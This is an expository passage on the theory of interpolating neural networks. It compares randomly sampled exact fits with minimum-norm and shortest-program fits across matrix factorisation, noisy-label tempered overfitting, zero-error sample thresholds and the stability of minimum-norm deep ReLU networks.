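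Suppose the learner sees every entry of the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) except the 1 in the bottom right corner, and guesses x for that entry. The matrix has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other.

With two layers and width one, every product has rank one, so an exact fit must satisfy 4x = 2 × 2, and every sampled fit gives the correct answer, x = 1. As the width grows, each entry of the product becomes a sum of many independent random terms. If we scale the weights so that each entry keeps a variance of τ², the entries approach independent Gaussians. The three observed entries then carry no information about the fourth, and the sampler draws x from N(0, τ²). Its expected squared error is 1 + τ², compared with 1 for the null predictor.

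The same happens with other measurements and other fixed depths. As the width goes to infinity, a sampled fit becomes no better in the unmeasured directions than a draw from the prior, which ignores the data. Gradient descent from small starting weights can still recover a low-rank matrix from suitable measurements, so sampling is provably worse in this problem.

Depth has the opposite effect. Each random factor stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply, so a product of many factors is close to rank one. For 2 × 2 factors with standard Gaussian entries, each extra factor in a long product halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger one, on geometric average. A nearly rank-one matrix with the three observed entries must have x close to 1.

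If the true matrix has rank one and the measurements are sufficient to identify it, the error of a sampled fit goes to zero as the depth grows, because the prior increasingly favours rank-one matrices. The prior must be normalised for this, or the product would shrink or grow without limit as factors are added. In matrix experiments, width hurt the sampler and depth helped it. But in the image experiments, depth made sampled networks worse under guess and check, and its effect was mixed in the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues, where the deeper network's typical fit was more accurate than the base network's in three of six cases.

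### Small matrices and small factors

The minimum-norm interpolator for this problem depends on whether the norm is applied to the matrix or to its factors. The exact fit with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries) sets x to zero. In general, this fit is zero in every unmeasured direction, so its error there equals that of the null predictor.

The result changes if the learner minimises the sum of the squared weights in two factors. The smallest possible sum for a given product W is twice the nuclear norm of W, provided the width is at least the smaller dimension of W. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so it favours low rank in the way that the ℓ₁ norm favours sparse vectors. For a 2 × 2 matrix, it is the square root of the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, which here gives

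√(24 + x² + 2|4x − 4|).

This is about 5.66 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 5 at x = 1. The smallest factors therefore recover the true matrix at any width of two or more, even though a sampled fit becomes useless as the width grows.

The smallest factors do not always recover the true matrix. If the missing entry is the 4 in the top left corner instead, the smallest pair of factors gives a 1 there, because the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has a nuclear norm of 4, while the true matrix has a nuclear norm of 5. Adding a third factor corrects this. The smallest sum of squared weights is then 3Σσᵢ^(2/3), where the σᵢ are the singular values. This sum is about 8.8 for the true matrix and 9.2 for the wrong one, and the true entry minimizes it. Depth thus strengthens the preference for low rank in the minimum-norm fit as well as in the sampled one.

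### Guarantees when a narrow network suffices

Buzaglo and colleagues prove that sampled networks generalise if a much narrower "teacher" network could have produced the labels without noise. Let p be the probability that one random guess computes exactly the teacher's function. Guess and check finds an exact fit within about 1/p guesses, so in effect it chooses from a list of about 1/p functions drawn before seeing the data. A function with an error above ε fits N examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. Once N is somewhat larger than log(1/p)/ε, the list is unlikely to contain a function that fits all N examples but has an error above ε.

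The exact result requires

N > [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)]/ε,

with natural logarithms and p below one half. The sampled network then has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability covers both the random data and the random draw.

To bound p, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that every weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. A wide "student" network can then reproduce a teacher of the same depth by copying its neurons and switching off the rest. This is easiest if each neuron has its own adjustable scale factor, because setting the scale and the bias to zero switches the neuron off and leaves its other weights free. With layer widths d_l for the student and d_l⋆ for the teacher,

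log(1/p) ≤ log Q · Σ_l (d_l⋆d⋆_{l−1} + 2d_l).

Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates, Q = 16, the teacher has two hidden layers of 10 neurons, and the student has two hidden layers of 1,000. About 142,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10% with probability 95% with scale factors, and about 333,000 are enough without them. A standard bound based on the student's 1.1 million parameters would require about 31 million examples.

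Even the best of these requirements grows in proportion to the student's width. The guarantee therefore does not apply when the width goes to infinity while the number of examples stays fixed, so it is compatible with the failure of very wide matrix factorisations. A version for continuous weights covers only two-layer networks and assumes that the training inputs stay away from the teacher's boundaries. In experiments with Gaussian inputs, the distance to these boundaries was so small that the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

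Buzaglo and colleagues also compare sampling with rules that select a simple network directly. Choosing the exact fit with the fewest parameters would require a number of examples roughly proportional to the size of the teacher, whatever the maximum width of the student. Known bounds for networks with a small Euclidean norm do not depend on the student's width either, but they grow exponentially with depth and require a margin that this problem does not provide.

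### Noisy labels, shortest programs and smallest networks

When labels are noisy, an exact fit must also encode the noise. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, study this setting for a learner that returns the shortest program that reproduces every training label. No algorithm can find that program in general, so the learner is an idealised oracle, like the minimum-norm oracle except that it minimises program length instead of norm.

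Suppose noise flips each label with probability ε, independently of the input, and a program of fixed length computes the true rule. Manoj and Srebro prove that, as the training set grows, the error on new noisy labels of the shortest program that fits the training data approaches 2ε(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, this is 18%, compared with 10% for the true rule, so overfitting is tempered.

Memorising the flipped labels in the fewest bits also affects new predictions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples have flipped labels. A program could list those 100 inputs and flip its predictions only for them, which would leave almost all new predictions unchanged. If identifying each input takes 20 bits, the list takes 2,000 bits.

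A shorter program searches a fixed collection of random-looking functions, each of which outputs 1 on a fraction ε of inputs. It stores only the position of a function that outputs 1 on exactly the flipped training examples. The position takes about N·H(ε) bits, where H is the binary entropy, or about 469 bits here, plus a small overhead. But on new inputs the function reverses a tenth of the predictions at random. The program is wrong when exactly one of the label and the prediction is flipped, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε).

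If the noise depends on the input, the limiting error is at most 1 − 2^−H(ε), or about 28% for ε = 0.1. This bound is below one half for any ε below one half. All these results assume that the same input never appears with two different labels, because no network could fit both.

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove the same limits for deep networks with binary inputs, weights of 0 or 1 and step activations. They compare the smallest network, which fits the data exactly with the fewest weights for its depth, to a typical network, drawn uniformly from all exact fits of a given shape. With independent noise, the expected error of both networks tends to 2ε(1 − ε), which is also the limit for the rule that copies the label of the nearest training input.

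The smallest network therefore has no advantage over a typical one in the limit. In noise-free linear regression, by contrast, the minimum-norm interpolator had half the error of a sampled fit because it predicted zero in directions the data did not determine. A network that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot reduce its error by predicting a value in between. The measure of size also differs, because the smallest network has the fewest weights, not the smallest norm.

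The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The networks need at least 16 layers.
- The number of examples N must grow faster than d₀² log d₀, where d₀ is the number of input bits, and faster than the fourth power of the number of neurons in the teacher, up to logarithms.
- For uniformly distributed inputs, N must also stay well below 2^(d₀/2), so that conflicting copies of an input are rare.
- A typical network's early layers must be wider than the teacher's by somewhat more than N^¾, while its total number of neurons, times a logarithm, must be much smaller than N.

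A typical network can still have far more weights than examples. For instance, if two neighbouring layers have N^0.8 neurons each, there are N^1.6 weights between them.

### An exact threshold for noise-free data

Without noise, the error of a sampled network can drop to exactly zero at a finite number of examples. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove this for regression by comparing the dimensions of two sets. The first is the whole space of weights, with dimension D. The second is the set of weights that compute the true function everywhere, with dimension D⋆. With probability one,

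D − D⋆ + 1

examples are enough.

Each new example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, which lowers the dimension of the set of wrong fits by one but removes none of the correct weights. After D − D⋆ + 1 examples, the wrong fits have a lower dimension than the correct ones, so a random draw from all exact fits has zero probability of producing a wrong one. For example, in the model f(x) = w₁w₂x with true function f(x) = x, D is 2 and the correct weights form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, so D⋆ is 1. The theorem requires two examples, although one is enough here.

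The result requires noise-free labels, a student that can represent the true function exactly, and inputs drawn from a continuous distribution. The model must also be analytic, which allows tanh and sigmoid activations but not ReLU.

For deep linear networks, Yoshida and colleagues show that the threshold is at most one more than the number of parameters in the teacher, however large the student is. This result is weaker than it sounds, because m + 1 noise-free examples fully determine a linear function of m inputs with a constant term, and the teacher has at least m + 1 parameters. The theorem therefore applies only when every exact fit is already correct, and does not cover the case in which exact fits still differ. It is consistent with the failure of wide matrix factorisations, which had too few measurements to determine the matrix.

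The bound is more informative for nonlinear networks. For a teacher and student of the same sizes as in the earlier example, but with tanh activations and real-valued labels, it is 12,022 examples, while the student has 1.1 million parameters. The bound again grows in proportion to the student's width.

Yoshida and colleagues show that if the weights are only within a distance r of an exact fit, and the number of examples reaches the threshold, the error is at most of order r² with high probability. They tested such near fits by guess and check on linear networks with two, four and six layers, and the errors were consistent with the bound. Their MNIST test is a less direct check of the theorem because they mainly used networks trained with Adam instead of random draws and had to estimate D⋆ from 30,000 trained networks. A gradient-free search on MNIST gave largely similar results.

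### Why the minimum-norm oracle is hypothetical for deep networks

No formula gives the smallest-norm weights with which a deep network fits its training data exactly. Finding them is a non-convex problem, so a search method can stop at a stationary point whose norm is far above the minimum.

The network f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, trained on the single input (1, 2) with label 2, can fit its data at a stationary point of the norm problem that is not the minimum. Setting a₂ = b₂ = 1 and the other weights to zero gives the smallest squared norm of any fit, which is 2. Setting a₁ = b₁ = √2 and the other weights to zero also fits, with a squared norm of 4. This second fit is a stationary point because a₂ and b₂ are both zero, so changing just one of them has no effect on the output. Both must change together for the network to use the second input and fit the label with a smaller norm.

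El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, avoid the search by assuming an oracle that returns the interpolating network with the smallest norm. They justify this by citing earlier theorems as evidence that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, converges to that network. But those theorems concern classification and show only that, under certain conditions, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the norm problem, which need not be the global minimum. Results about the oracle therefore do not automatically apply to trained networks.

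El Harzli and colleagues ask when the oracle is stable, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes its prediction on a typical new input. Stability matters because the network fits every training example exactly, so if replacing an example barely changes the predictions, a network trained without that example must also predict it nearly correctly.

Even with an oracle, stability is hard to prove, because the two smallest fits, before and after the swap, may have very different weights. The theorem therefore compares functions instead of weights, under three conditions:

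- Some network whose weight matrices all have a Frobenius norm of at most B fits the data, even as the training set grows.
- The early layers of the smallest fit, read along the main direction of the next weight matrix, are already stable to within η, which shrinks as a power of the number of examples.
- That next matrix is nearly rank one, so it passes on little more than a single number.

If the training set is large enough, the whole network is then stable. The nearly rank-one layer passes on little more than a single number, so the later layers have little information to distinguish inputs. That number cannot be close to zero, because the later layers would need large weights to amplify it into the correct label, and the smallest fit avoids large weights.

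The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For a network with L layers whose kth matrix is exactly rank one, the whole network is stable to within a constant times (1 + B^(2L−k+1))η, where η is the instability of the early layers. With B = 2, L = 10 and k = 2, the factor in parentheses is about 524,000.

The theorem needs the low-rank condition. El Harzli and colleagues construct a problem in which the early layers of the smallest fit are stable but the next layer is not close to rank one. Replacing one training example can then change the network's prediction by a fixed amount, however large the training set is. They do not prove that the early layers of minimum-norm networks are stable in general, so it is still unknown how often the theorem applies.
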